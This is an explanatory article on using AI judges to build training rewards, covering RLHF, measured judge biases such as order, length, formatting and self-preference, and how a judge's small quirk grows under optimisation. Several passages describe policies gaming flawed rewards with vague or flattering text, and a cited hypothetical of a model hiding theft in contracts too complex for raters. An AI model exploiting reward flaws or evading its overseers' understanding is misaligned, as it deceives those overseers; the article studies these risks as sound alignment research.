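# Whether AI-assisted reward specification follows human preferences or the quirks of the assisting AI

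## What does it mean to specify a reward with an AI's help?

Reward specification is the part of training an AI system in which developers decide what the system should get a high score for. This score is called the reward, and training pushes the system to increase it. The system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is the network that reads a request and produces text. Some rewards are easy to write down, such as whether a chess program wins or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Most of what people want from AI cannot be scored this simply, so developers have to build the reward from human judgements, and they increasingly use a second AI system, the assisting model, to help. The assisting model can save labour and catch errors that people miss. It can also introduce its own quirks into the reward, and the training process alone provides no way to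 distinguish those quirks from the wishes of the people who wanted the system built.

Suppose a consultancy wants to train a language model to write long research reports, such as sixty pages on whether a coastal town should build a flood barrier. No program can check whether such a report is good, so someone has to read it and judge.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that gives higher scores to outputs people would tend to pick. The policy, which is the model being trained to do the task, then produces new outputs. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*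 (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, describes this as separating the "what" from the "how". The reward model learns what the user wants, and the policy learns how to produce it. This also means people don't have to judge everything the policy does, which would be impractical when an algorithm can take weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game.

Raters find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to give each a mark out of ten. Leike and colleagues note that people are generally poor at training a system with direct numerical rewards, partly because the marks they give depend on how the system is behaving at the time. Comparisons also suit tasks that have no correct answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder, but still calls preferences an imperfect way to formulate the problem.

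Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a hidden score r and sets the probability that a person picks output A over output B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a rater picks one report over another depends only on the gap between the reports' scores. If the scores are equal, each report has a 50% chance. If 75 of 100 raters pick report A, the gap that fits is ln 3, about 1.10, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1.10)) is 0.75. If 90 of 100 pick it, the gap is ln 9, about 2.20. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

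In practice, most pairs get only one or a few labels, and the reward model learns to score reports from features that recur across thousands of pairs. If raters usually pick the report that states how uncertain its cost estimate is, the reward model will score such reports higher, including ones no person ever reads. This generalization makes the method affordable, but it also spreads any systematic bias in the labels well beyond the pairs where it first appeared.

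Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that every RLHF algorithm assumes, explicitly or implicitly, some model of how people form preferences, and that a model that describes people poorly risks a poor estimate of what they value. They propose influencing how raters express preferences so that their choices better fit the assumed model, and they ran human studies to test whether this can be done without changing what the raters value. So even without an assisting AI, the labels depend partly on how someone set up the question.

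### Why developers bring in another model

The plainest reason to use an AI's help is the expense of human feedback. Leike and colleagues list the amount of feedback as the first challenge, and ask whether a reward model can become accurate enough with the data developers can label on a realistic budget. In the consultancy example, a language model can read two sixty-page reports in minutes. If an expert needs a working day to compare them carefully, ten thousand such comparisons would take that expert more than forty years.

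Raters may also be unable to judge the work at all, a problem that more money would not solve. According to Leike and colleagues, this can happen because the domain is very technical (machine code), very complex (a corporate network, a folded protein) or slow to show its effects (a new gene in an ecosystem). In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, a call for research proposals, Cotra warns that a capable model trained on human feedback may avoid obvious theft but still enter financial contracts so complicated that nobody notices they amount to theft. Raters could mark down whatever they do not understand, but Cotra argues that this would throw away much of the model's value, and that developers who train on crude outcome measures such as profit may outcompete those who take this approach.

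*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, follows the same reasoning. It argues that developers can for now pay people to answer most of the questions that training raises, but that this will stop working and AI systems will then have to help with the supervision. The essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* has a more ambitious aim. It seeks a training procedure with which a group of people could get a model to do a fuzzy task better than they could do it themselves, and ideally better than they could recognise. People pursuing that aim will need help judging the model's work, and will have trouble checking that help.

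### Four places where the assisting model enters

In the simplest arrangement, the assisting model replaces the human rater. It reads two flood-barrier reports and picks one, and its choice goes into the Bradley-Terry formula just as a person's would. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and a model in this role is called an AI judge. The reward model learns to give high scores to whatever the judge systematically favours, which might include executive summaries in bullet points.

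The assisting model can instead write the standard that something else uses for grading. The consultancy might ask it for a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each: ten for a cost estimate with a stated range, five for comparisons with other towns, and five for clear prose. Or it might ask for a program that counts sources and checks that the figures in the tables add up. A person can read every criterion in a rubric but can't see the criteria behind a judge's bare verdict. Omissions from a rubric are harder to notice. Leike and colleagues warn that when people split an evaluation into parts, the parts must cover everything, because the new system may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If the rubric doesn't mention who pays for the barrier, the policy can handle that question badly without losing any reward.

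In the third arrangement, a human makes the choice and the assisting model advises by summarising each report, flagging doubtful claims and looking up references. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learns to write fantasy novels. The user has no time to read every draft, so an assistant extracts the plot, checks the grammar, summarises how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. The records will show the resulting label as human, but the rater has seen the sixty pages largely through the assistant's selection. If the assistant flags every missing citation but seldom flags a weak causal argument, a conscientious rater will penalise missing citations and may overlook weak arguments.

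The least visible role is choosing what the rater gets asked. Human hours are scarce, so it makes sense to spend them on the doubtful cases, and Leike and colleagues suggest that the system in training help decide when it needs feedback, for instance by estimating its own uncertainty. For the consultancy, an assisting model might look through a thousand pairs of reports and send the fifty closest calls to an engineer. The model need not give the engineer an opinion about any report, but the pairs it rates with high confidence never reach a person. If it is wrongly confident that the longer report is always better, nobody gets the chance to disagree. One idea on Cotra's list is closely related, but it selects among the rater's answers instead of the questions. Automated checks would throw out human judgements likely to be wrong, or give more weight to those likely to be right.

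A developer can combine these steps in one pipeline, where one copy of a model drafts the rubric, a second applies it, and a third sends the hard cases to a person.

### What counts as a quirk

A quirk here means a systematic preference of the assisting model that the people concerned do not share. Two other things look much like a quirk from the outside.

Random errors by an AI judge can weaken the reward signal without changing which report ranks higher, while a consistent bias can reverse the order. In the earlier example, 75 of 100 people pick report A over report B, a reward gap of 1.10. If an AI judge has the same preferences but gives the wrong answer at random one time in five, it will pick A in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of cases. The fitted gap shrinks to about 0.62, but A still ranks higher. Suppose a second judge has the same preferences and makes no such errors, but adds 1.5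 points to any report with a bulleted summary, which B has and A lacks. The gap becomes 1.10 − 1.50 = −0.40, so this judge picks A only 40% of the time and B gets the higher reward. Collecting more labels helps with the first judge, because the reward model can estimate a small gap accurately with enough data, but with the second judge more labels only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order.

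A disagreement between the AI judge and the human rater can also look like a quirk of the AI when the AI is right. On page 47 of report A, the author mistakenly discounts future flood damage at a rate that makes the barrier look worthless. The rater misses the error and picks A, while the judge catches it and picks B. The rater would also have picked B if she had noticed the error, so a reward built on the judge's choice follows her preference better than one built on her own choice.

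These cases call for different responses, and the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two evaluators pick the same output, does not separate them. Imagine three judges that each agree with the consultancy's raters 80% of the time. The first disagrees at random. The second disagrees always in favour of the longer report, and the third only where the rater overlooked an arithmetic mistake. They have the same score, and only the second has a quirk. Telling them apart requires a look at which pairs they disagree on, and some view of what the rater would have chosen with more time and better information. (AI judges do have measurable biases, length among them; how large these are is a question for the next section.)

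### Which preferences, and whose

The phrase "what the human wants" is ambiguous, as Tallinn and Ngo discuss in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a book chapter on supervising highly capable AI systems. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (the ones a person's choices show), ideal preferences, interests and values. An AI system could align with any of these and conflict with the others.

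What counts as a quirk depends on which human preference we use as the standard. Suppose the rater tells the consultancy that she likes short reports, and in quick comparisons she picks the shorter one. Given an afternoon, she prefers the long one because it answers objections that the town council will raise. A judge that favours length has a quirk by her stated preference, but a smaller one or none by her considered preference. Cotra's call includes a way to make "considered" testable: collect human evaluations after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, train a model on them, and check whether it predicts what people conclude after five hours.

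Tallinn and Ngo give a reason for caution about using the most idealised version of people's preferences, what they would want if they knew everything. If the target is a person's ideal preferences, she is no longer the authority on what the system should do, and the system might act on the belief that it understands her better than she understands herself. They settle on the more modest aim that the system should try to do only what she intends, within the task she has delegated. The same danger exists when a model helps a rater grade reports. Someone can defend any quirk of the model as a preference the rater would come to share on reflection, and unless the rater actually does the reflecting, no observation counts against the defence.

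Raters may also have no preference to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the context. They place raters' responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no signal, to genuine preferences. In two RLHF datasets they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions rather than being random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These results weaken the idea that human labels are a clean standard against which an assisting model's leanings would stand out. They also show how much a seemingly technical choice, such as whose answers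 to drop, can change the result, and a developer might well hand that choice to an assisting model. Where raters have no view, a model's consistent taste becomes the reward because no human preference counters it. That taste is still a quirk by the definition above, since nobody shares it, but it doesn't override anyone's preference.

Raters may also disagree with each other. If 60 of 100 raters want a technical appendix in the flood report and 40 don't, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives the appendix a reward advantage of ln 1.5, about 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward will include an appendix every time, so the 40 are overruled even without an AI judge. If the comparisons come instead from an AI judge that picks the appendix 90% of the time, the advantage rises to 2.20. The judge has then exaggerated the majority's preference and contradicted the minority's. Tallinn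 and Ngo point out that a system is always aligned with somebody in particular. The consultancy, the council that pays it and the residents behind the barrier could each find different quirks in the same reward.

Leike and colleagues deliberately set all this aside, calling it the "preference payload", and confine themselves to one system and one user. That is a fair way to make a technical problem tractable, but the commenter Wei Dai challenged it at the time, in the comments under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the forum post that announced the agenda. He asked about the danger that human users are themselves unreliable outside familiar situations. Leike replied that the problem was obviously important but outside the scope of a paper about a single system and a single user. Wei Dai answered that the difficulty arises even with a single user. He compared the user to a system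 whose values produce sensible answers over a narrow range of situations and, beyond it, a mixture of "I don't know" and random extrapolation. Under a naive definition of alignment, he wrote, a helper that optimises for those extrapolations would count as aligned with the user, which many people would find unacceptable.

### Recursive reward modelling and the worry about errors

Recursive reward modelling, described in that 2018 agenda, is a specific way of using AI to help evaluate AI. People first train an agent with ordinary reward modelling on a task they can judge unaided. At each later step, the user trains a new agent with the previous agent's help in evaluating outcomes. One worked example resembles the consultancy's case. To train a system that runs experiments and writes a research paper, the user first trains another to review whether the experiments were sound and whether the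 paper is clear, novel and faithful to its results.

The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede exceptions, such as bare yes-or-no answers, which can be as hard to check as to find, though the assumption holds again if the user also requires an explanation. If the assumption holds, each assistant has a simpler and narrower job than the system it helps to judge, and a chain of assistants can work up to tasks that no person could assess alone. They compare the chain to a company in which every manager assesses only their own direct reports. They also acknowledge that the user's share of the work shrinks, and that she leaves more and more details to automated systems as she comes to trust them. An assistant's own preferences would enter through those details.

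In the same comment thread, Leike described one form of this help, in which one system proposes a plan and another names its largest weakness. The human decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan on that basis. In logical notation, the planner succeeds if ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that there is a plan x that the human still passes whatever weakness y anyone names. Paul Christiano, whose related proposal of iterated amplification comes up in a later section, called the analogy loose because no step really finds the optimum. With a real assistant, the plan is therefore tested only against the weaknesses that this assistant tends to name, and it can pass because its faults are of a kind the assistant habitually overlooks.

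Leike and colleagues list as an important open question whether errors accumulate, with a narrow agent's mistakes leading to larger mistakes in the agent trained with its help. They hope the process can correct itself, for instance through ensembles (several agents that judge the same thing) or through agents trained to look for mistakes. If one could bound the accumulation, one could argue by induction that every agent in the chain is aligned, because the first is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce the next. But ensembles help most with errors that differ between members, and they won't correct a preference that every member shares, such as one for bulleted summaries. A quirk also need not be an error at the assistant's own task, since an assistant can summarise every report accurately and still always put the costs first.

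In a later call, Cotra names two strategies: training helper models that point out flaws or fetch information for human raters, and breaking the evaluation of a complex task into smaller subquestions that raters can answer with confidence. Cotra does not discuss what happens if the helper has leanings of its own, or offer the subquestions as a remedy. The scheme from Leike and colleagues also involves splitting, but the user hands the pieces to the previous agent and combines its answers, so the assistant's leanings can affect every piece. In Cotra's version, people answer the subquestions, and an assisting model, if there is one, can influence the result only through what it tells them, which questions it asks them and how it combines their answers.

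## How closely do AI judges match people?

The most direct way to use an assisting model is to let it label the comparisons. The case for this began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harms. They wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model judged outputs against it. They did this partly to make supervision cheaper. A written list also makes the aims of training easier to inspect, and developers can change those aims without collecting new labels.

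Unlike that work, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) compared AI labels directly with human labels. It covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The labeller, a 2023 Google language model called PaLM 2 Large, received instructions, the post or conversation, and two responses numbered 1 and 2. On two of the tasks, the best results came when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers then took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its answer and scaled them to add up to one. They repeated this with the responses in reverse order and averaged the results. A label could therefore be 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, and the reward model was trained on these fractions instead of on a simple choice between the two.

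With the best prompt for each task, the AI labeller agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Agreement on summaries was 62.7% for a much smaller version of PaLM 2.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies on each kind of label and asked people to rate the results. The baseline was a model that had learned from example answers but had no reward training. On summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to this baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback policy. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, the two policies were statistically tied. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as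 much as human labels.

The AI labeller that contradicted the human harmlessness labels more than a quarter of the time produced the policy that people found harmless most often. This isn't surprising if most of its disagreements were random errors. The human labels may also have been noisy. But evaluators can prefer two policies equally often overall even when one has a quirk that they don't notice or don't mind. Lee and colleagues warn that the labeller's biases may pass into the policy, and they still regard trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

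### Agreement today, and what limits it

In recent papers, AI judges match people much more closely when the question leaves less room for taste. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, the judge had a reference answer to check against and matched human labels 92.67% of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge decided whether a response broke a particular rule. It agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Agreement is lower when judges decide which output is better overall. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of samples. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried nine prompting and voting strategies on five judges and got at most 71.0% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions with human preference labels.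 That figure is low partly because Soumik counted a "tie" verdict as wrong unless the human label was also a tie.

Percentages can flatter a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance given how often each evaluator uses each verdict:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

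In the co-scientist study, GPT-5-Thinking had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.44 with the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts almost as often, at 73.9%, but its kappa was only 0.27. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. Some judges do reach human levels of kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average of 0.801 between people and 0.806 between GPT-4.5 and people.

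Researchers score an AI judge against individual people's choices, so no judge can reach 100% when people disagree with each other. For example, if two randomly chosen raters pick the same report from a pair 75% of the time, the best possible judge always picks the report most people prefer, but its score depends on how the disagreement is distributed. If every pair splits the raters about 85 to 15, this judge agrees with an individual rater about 85% of the time. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half, it agrees only 75% of the time. In general, if two raters agree at a rate a, the best possible score against individual raters lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, and the two cases above are the extremes for a = 0.75.

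*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) quotes MT-Bench figures in which people agreed with each other on 81–82% of comparisons and with GPT-4 on 80–85%. By the formula, the highest agreement with people that any judge could reach on this benchmark is somewhere between 81% and 90%. GPT-4 may have been close to that limit, or systematic disagreement with people may have left it several points short.

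Noisy labels also make judges look closer in ability than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges. Their kappas all fell between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, which uses human preference labels, but ranged from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, where each question has an unambiguous right answer.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) claims that in subjective domains, well-prompted AI judges perform at or above the level of agreement between people. Similar claims are common, but some of the comparisons behind them are uneven. Lee and colleagues compared their labeller's 78% on summaries with an estimated 73–77% between human raters, but they had kept only the pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of persuasive arguments matched the human majority 72.0% of the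 time, while pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time. A majority vote is easier to match than a single rater because individual quirks partly cancel out. The same study also included a fairer test, which left out one person at a time and compared how well that person and the judge matched everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person 84.1% of the time. This makes it a good substitute for a single rater on average accuracy, but doesn't show whether its errors lean in one direction.

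### Order of presentation

Researchers look for such a bias by changing a feature of the comparison that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes. The simplest test is to swap the order of the two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) did this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. To correct for chance, they also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. After this correction, the swap changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, and at most 6% for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

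Some cheaper models still have an order bias, and its direction varies. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its order-dependent verdicts favoured the second summary 273 times and the first 27 times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. These cost far less than ordinary language-model judges, which makes them attractive for mass labelling, but all eight had an order bias. In the worst of them, order changed 24% of verdicts.

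Order bias is still among the least worrying quirks for reward specification. Developers can show the judge each pair in both orders and average the answers, as Lee and colleagues did. Even if they only shuffle the order, a bias toward whichever report comes second acts much like random error, because it favors neither kind of report.

### Length and style

A preference for length is harder to test, because a longer answer may be better. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, used human choices as the standard. They split a dataset of human-labelled conversations by whether the person had picked the longer or the shorter one, and checked how often the judge agreed in each group. A judge that follows people should agree equally often in both. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed much more often when the person had picked the longer conversation,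 scoring 0.328 and 0.428 on a scale where zero means that length makes no difference to agreement. People in this dataset also leaned towards longer answers, but less than the models did.

Newer AI judges no longer all lean the same way on length. Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length without adding anything that should change the verdict, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are hard to distinguish from zero. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, and all five of their 2026 judges marked the padded answer down often enough to count as biased. Neither study measured how people would judge the padded answers. People might well mark padding down too, so these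 results don't show whether the judges' preferences are quirks.

Formatting produced the largest effect in Soumik's study. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. On the same scale, where zero means no preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured Markdown by 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.68 and Llama by 0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10. Soumik gave 30 of the pairs to two human annotators, who chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On those pairs, four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 18 points, so the judge at 73% might not differ from people at all, but the one at 97% clearly does.

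Attention to style is not always a fault in an AI judge. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The problem is when a judge favors a style more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested for this by adding one feature at a time to answers (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and comparing how often people and models preferred the rewritten version. For reward models, the gap was smallest for structure, at about 15%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Language models acting as judges exceeded people's preference most clearly for vague and flattering answers. A policy trained on such a judge could earn reward for authoritative-sounding but vague statements about a flood barrier, for example.

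Newer judges still react to emotional tone as well. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language-model judges were no more resistant than those of 2024. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were justified.

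### Does a judge favour its own work?

A judge may also rate its own outputs higher than they deserve, which researchers call self-preference. Counting how often a model picks its own answer over another model's can't isolate this bias, because a strong model's answer is often the better one.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to hold quality constant while measuring whether models favour their own answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 questions, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of ten. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The self-preference score was the rate at which a model picked its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it picked one designated answer both times when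 neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, which means it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to zero.

The method's weak point is that two AI judges decided which answers counted as equal. Three human experts checked this by grouping answers by quality, and they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. The subtraction also removes one confound only partly. A model that favors bullet points and uses many of them will pick its own answers more often than equally good plain ones, even if it has no bias toward its own answers as such.

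*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges prefer their own work when writing style is removed. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored all ten models' selections on a seven-point scale without knowing whose they were. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every judge rated its selections highly. After the researchers corrected for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was +0.003, effectively zero.

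In a second experiment, the researchers told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "own" label regardless of the true source, which made no significant difference itself. When they repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label again raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores.

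The two studies can both be right, because a judge's preference for its own style could produce the first result and would disappear in the second. For training, this preference matters more than whether the judge wrote the output. As Saito and colleagues point out, the judge in RLAIF usually compares two outputs from the same model, so it can't favor its own output over another model's. It can still reward whichever output looks more like its own writing. Authorship labels become a risk when a pipeline tells a model that it is reviewing its own work.

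### Moral and cultural verdicts

A judge's choice is partly moral when one report would protect the harbour businesses and another the poorer streets behind them. Some of the evidence on moral judgment also favours AI. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, and that people can rate a model's moral advice as highly as a professional ethicist's.

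However, matching the average person is a limited achievement when people differ. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 replication by Takemoto in which larger models' choices were close to overall human preferences but exaggerated them, to the point of being almost deterministic. A judge like this would score well on agreement with the majority, but it would distort the reward in the same way as the judge in the technical-appendix example.

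The match also varies between communities. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral decisions in several languages with the values of native speakers and found only sparse and inconsistent links. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) cites work in which ChatGPT followed American norms closely and other work in which models understated moral differences between groups. A town council outside the United States could get labels that don't closely match the values of its residents or of any other community. These studies mostly test the moral judgments models give when asked directly. Their results make it likely that the same leanings affect how models compare other systems' outputs, but the studies don't measure that effect.

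### Human raters have quirks too

People show some of the same biases as AI judges, so it would be unfair to expect AI judges to be free of them. The raters in Saito and colleagues' dataset tended to prefer longer answers. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. Raters also get tired, and after many reports in a day they may judge by whatever is easiest to see.

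A common argument is that people's quirks differ and partly cancel out when their ratings are averaged, while a single AI judge repeats the same quirk on every pair. Suppose raters favour bulleted summaries by 0.3 reward points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between raters. The average across 100 raters would be about 0.3, give or take 0.1. A single AI judge with a leaning of 1.5 would favour the bulleted summary by 1.5 points every time it was compared with one without bullets.

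The evidence supports only part of this reply. Averaging removes only the quirks that raters don't share. Pooled human data still showed the lean towards length, and the inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found among raters also tended in particular directions. The reply's claim about AI judges is better supported. When Lukassen and colleagues sent 2026 judges the same preference question twice, the judges gave the same verdict 91% to 98% of the time, so any quirk in those verdicts will recur too.

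Using several judges could restore some of the variety in preferences about length, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lean in different directions. It would help less with formatting, since four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured Markdown. Lukassen and colleagues found that misleading cues caused errors in typed decision models and ordinary judges on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95, though some of these models share a common ancestor. In the co-scientist study, a majority vote of three judges matched the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than GPT-5-Thinking alone.

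*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested AI judges against people's preferences about advertising in AI responses. A majority vote of eight judges with no training on those preferences scored roughly three to five points lower than a single small judge trained on them.

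## How does a small quirk in the reward grow during training?

The studies so far tested AI judges on existing pairs of outputs. Training instead uses the judges to search a huge number of possible outputs for the ones with the highest reward, so a feature that a judge overrates can be rare in ordinary outputs but common among those with the highest reward. The harm depends less on how often the judge is wrong than on what kinds of errors it makes.

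### Value, quirk and noise

The score that a judge gives to an output x has three parts:

r(x) = h(x) + q(x) + ε

Here h(x) is the human value of the output, or how highly the people concerned would rate it. The quirk q(x) is how much the judge consistently overrates or underrates that output. The noise ε is random error that changes each time the judge scores it.

If the judge scores the same report m times, averaging the scores divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m but does not change the quirk. A reward model similarly reduces the noise but keeps the quirk when it learns from many reports that share a feature.

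*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tests how noisy labels affect reward models. A large reward model stood in for the human, so the researchers knew the "true" reward of every answer. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In some runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of these labels contradicted the large model's ranking. With both clean and noisy labels, the highest true reward reached rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained about 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones.

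Their proof for noisy labels shows why random errors need not ruin the result. Each answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the number of comparisons grows, the true reward of the top-scoring answer approaches that of the best answer available, even though many single verdicts are wrong. Noise still increases the amount of data needed, and additional data helps less and less. Raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

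The errors in this experiment were random by design. If the large model had a bias toward bulleted summaries, that bias would have counted as part of the true reward, and the small models would have learned it accurately.

### A judge that often disagrees and does little harm

Suppose the human value of the consultancy's draft reports follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's quirk is also normal, with standard deviation 0.5, and has nothing to do with human value. Leave the noise out. The judge's scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and their correlation with human value is 1/√1.25, or 0.894. For two normal quantities with correlation ρ, the chance that they rank a random pair the same way is

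1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which gives an agreement rate of about 85%.

The simplest way to optimise against this judge is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n drafts and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. With a perfect judge, the best of 16 drafts has an average human value of 1.77. With the quirky judge, the chosen draft averages 1.77 × 0.894 = 1.58. The developer still gets 89% of the possible gain, even though the judge disagrees with people on one pair in seven. That percentage is the same for any number of drafts, so choosing from more drafts always raises the average human value of the chosen report.

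The judge does overstate the result. It gives the winning draft an average score of 1.97, of which 1.58 is human value and 0.39 is quirk. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for quantities with mean zero is

E[h | r] = r × Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(q))

In this example, human value makes up 80% of any score on average. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If this were the only effect, true reward would always rise along with the measured reward.

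Unlike noise, a quirk doesn't shrink when scores are averaged. In the same example, if the term with standard deviation 0.5 were noise, averaging 25 scores per draft would reduce its standard deviation to 0.1, and the best of 16 drafts would have a human value of 1.76. Because a quirk is the same in every scoring, the human value stays at 1.58.

### A judge that almost always agrees and does great harm

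Now suppose 1% of drafts contain an approving quotation from an unnamed expert. People mark such drafts down by 1 point, while the judge marks them up by 5. The judge and the people agree exactly on the rest of each draft's quality, which again follows a standard normal distribution.

A random pair contains one draft with the quotation and one without in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of cases. In about 76% of those, the judge and the people pick different drafts. They therefore disagree on 1.5% of all pairs, and the agreement rate is 98.5%. Best-of-n selection with this judge gives the following averages:

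| Drafts per selection | Winners with the quotation | Judge's score of the winner | Human value of the winner | Human value with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 1.30 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.3 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 95% | 5.6 | −0.07 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 99% | 6.1 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 7.5 | 1.50 | 3.8 |

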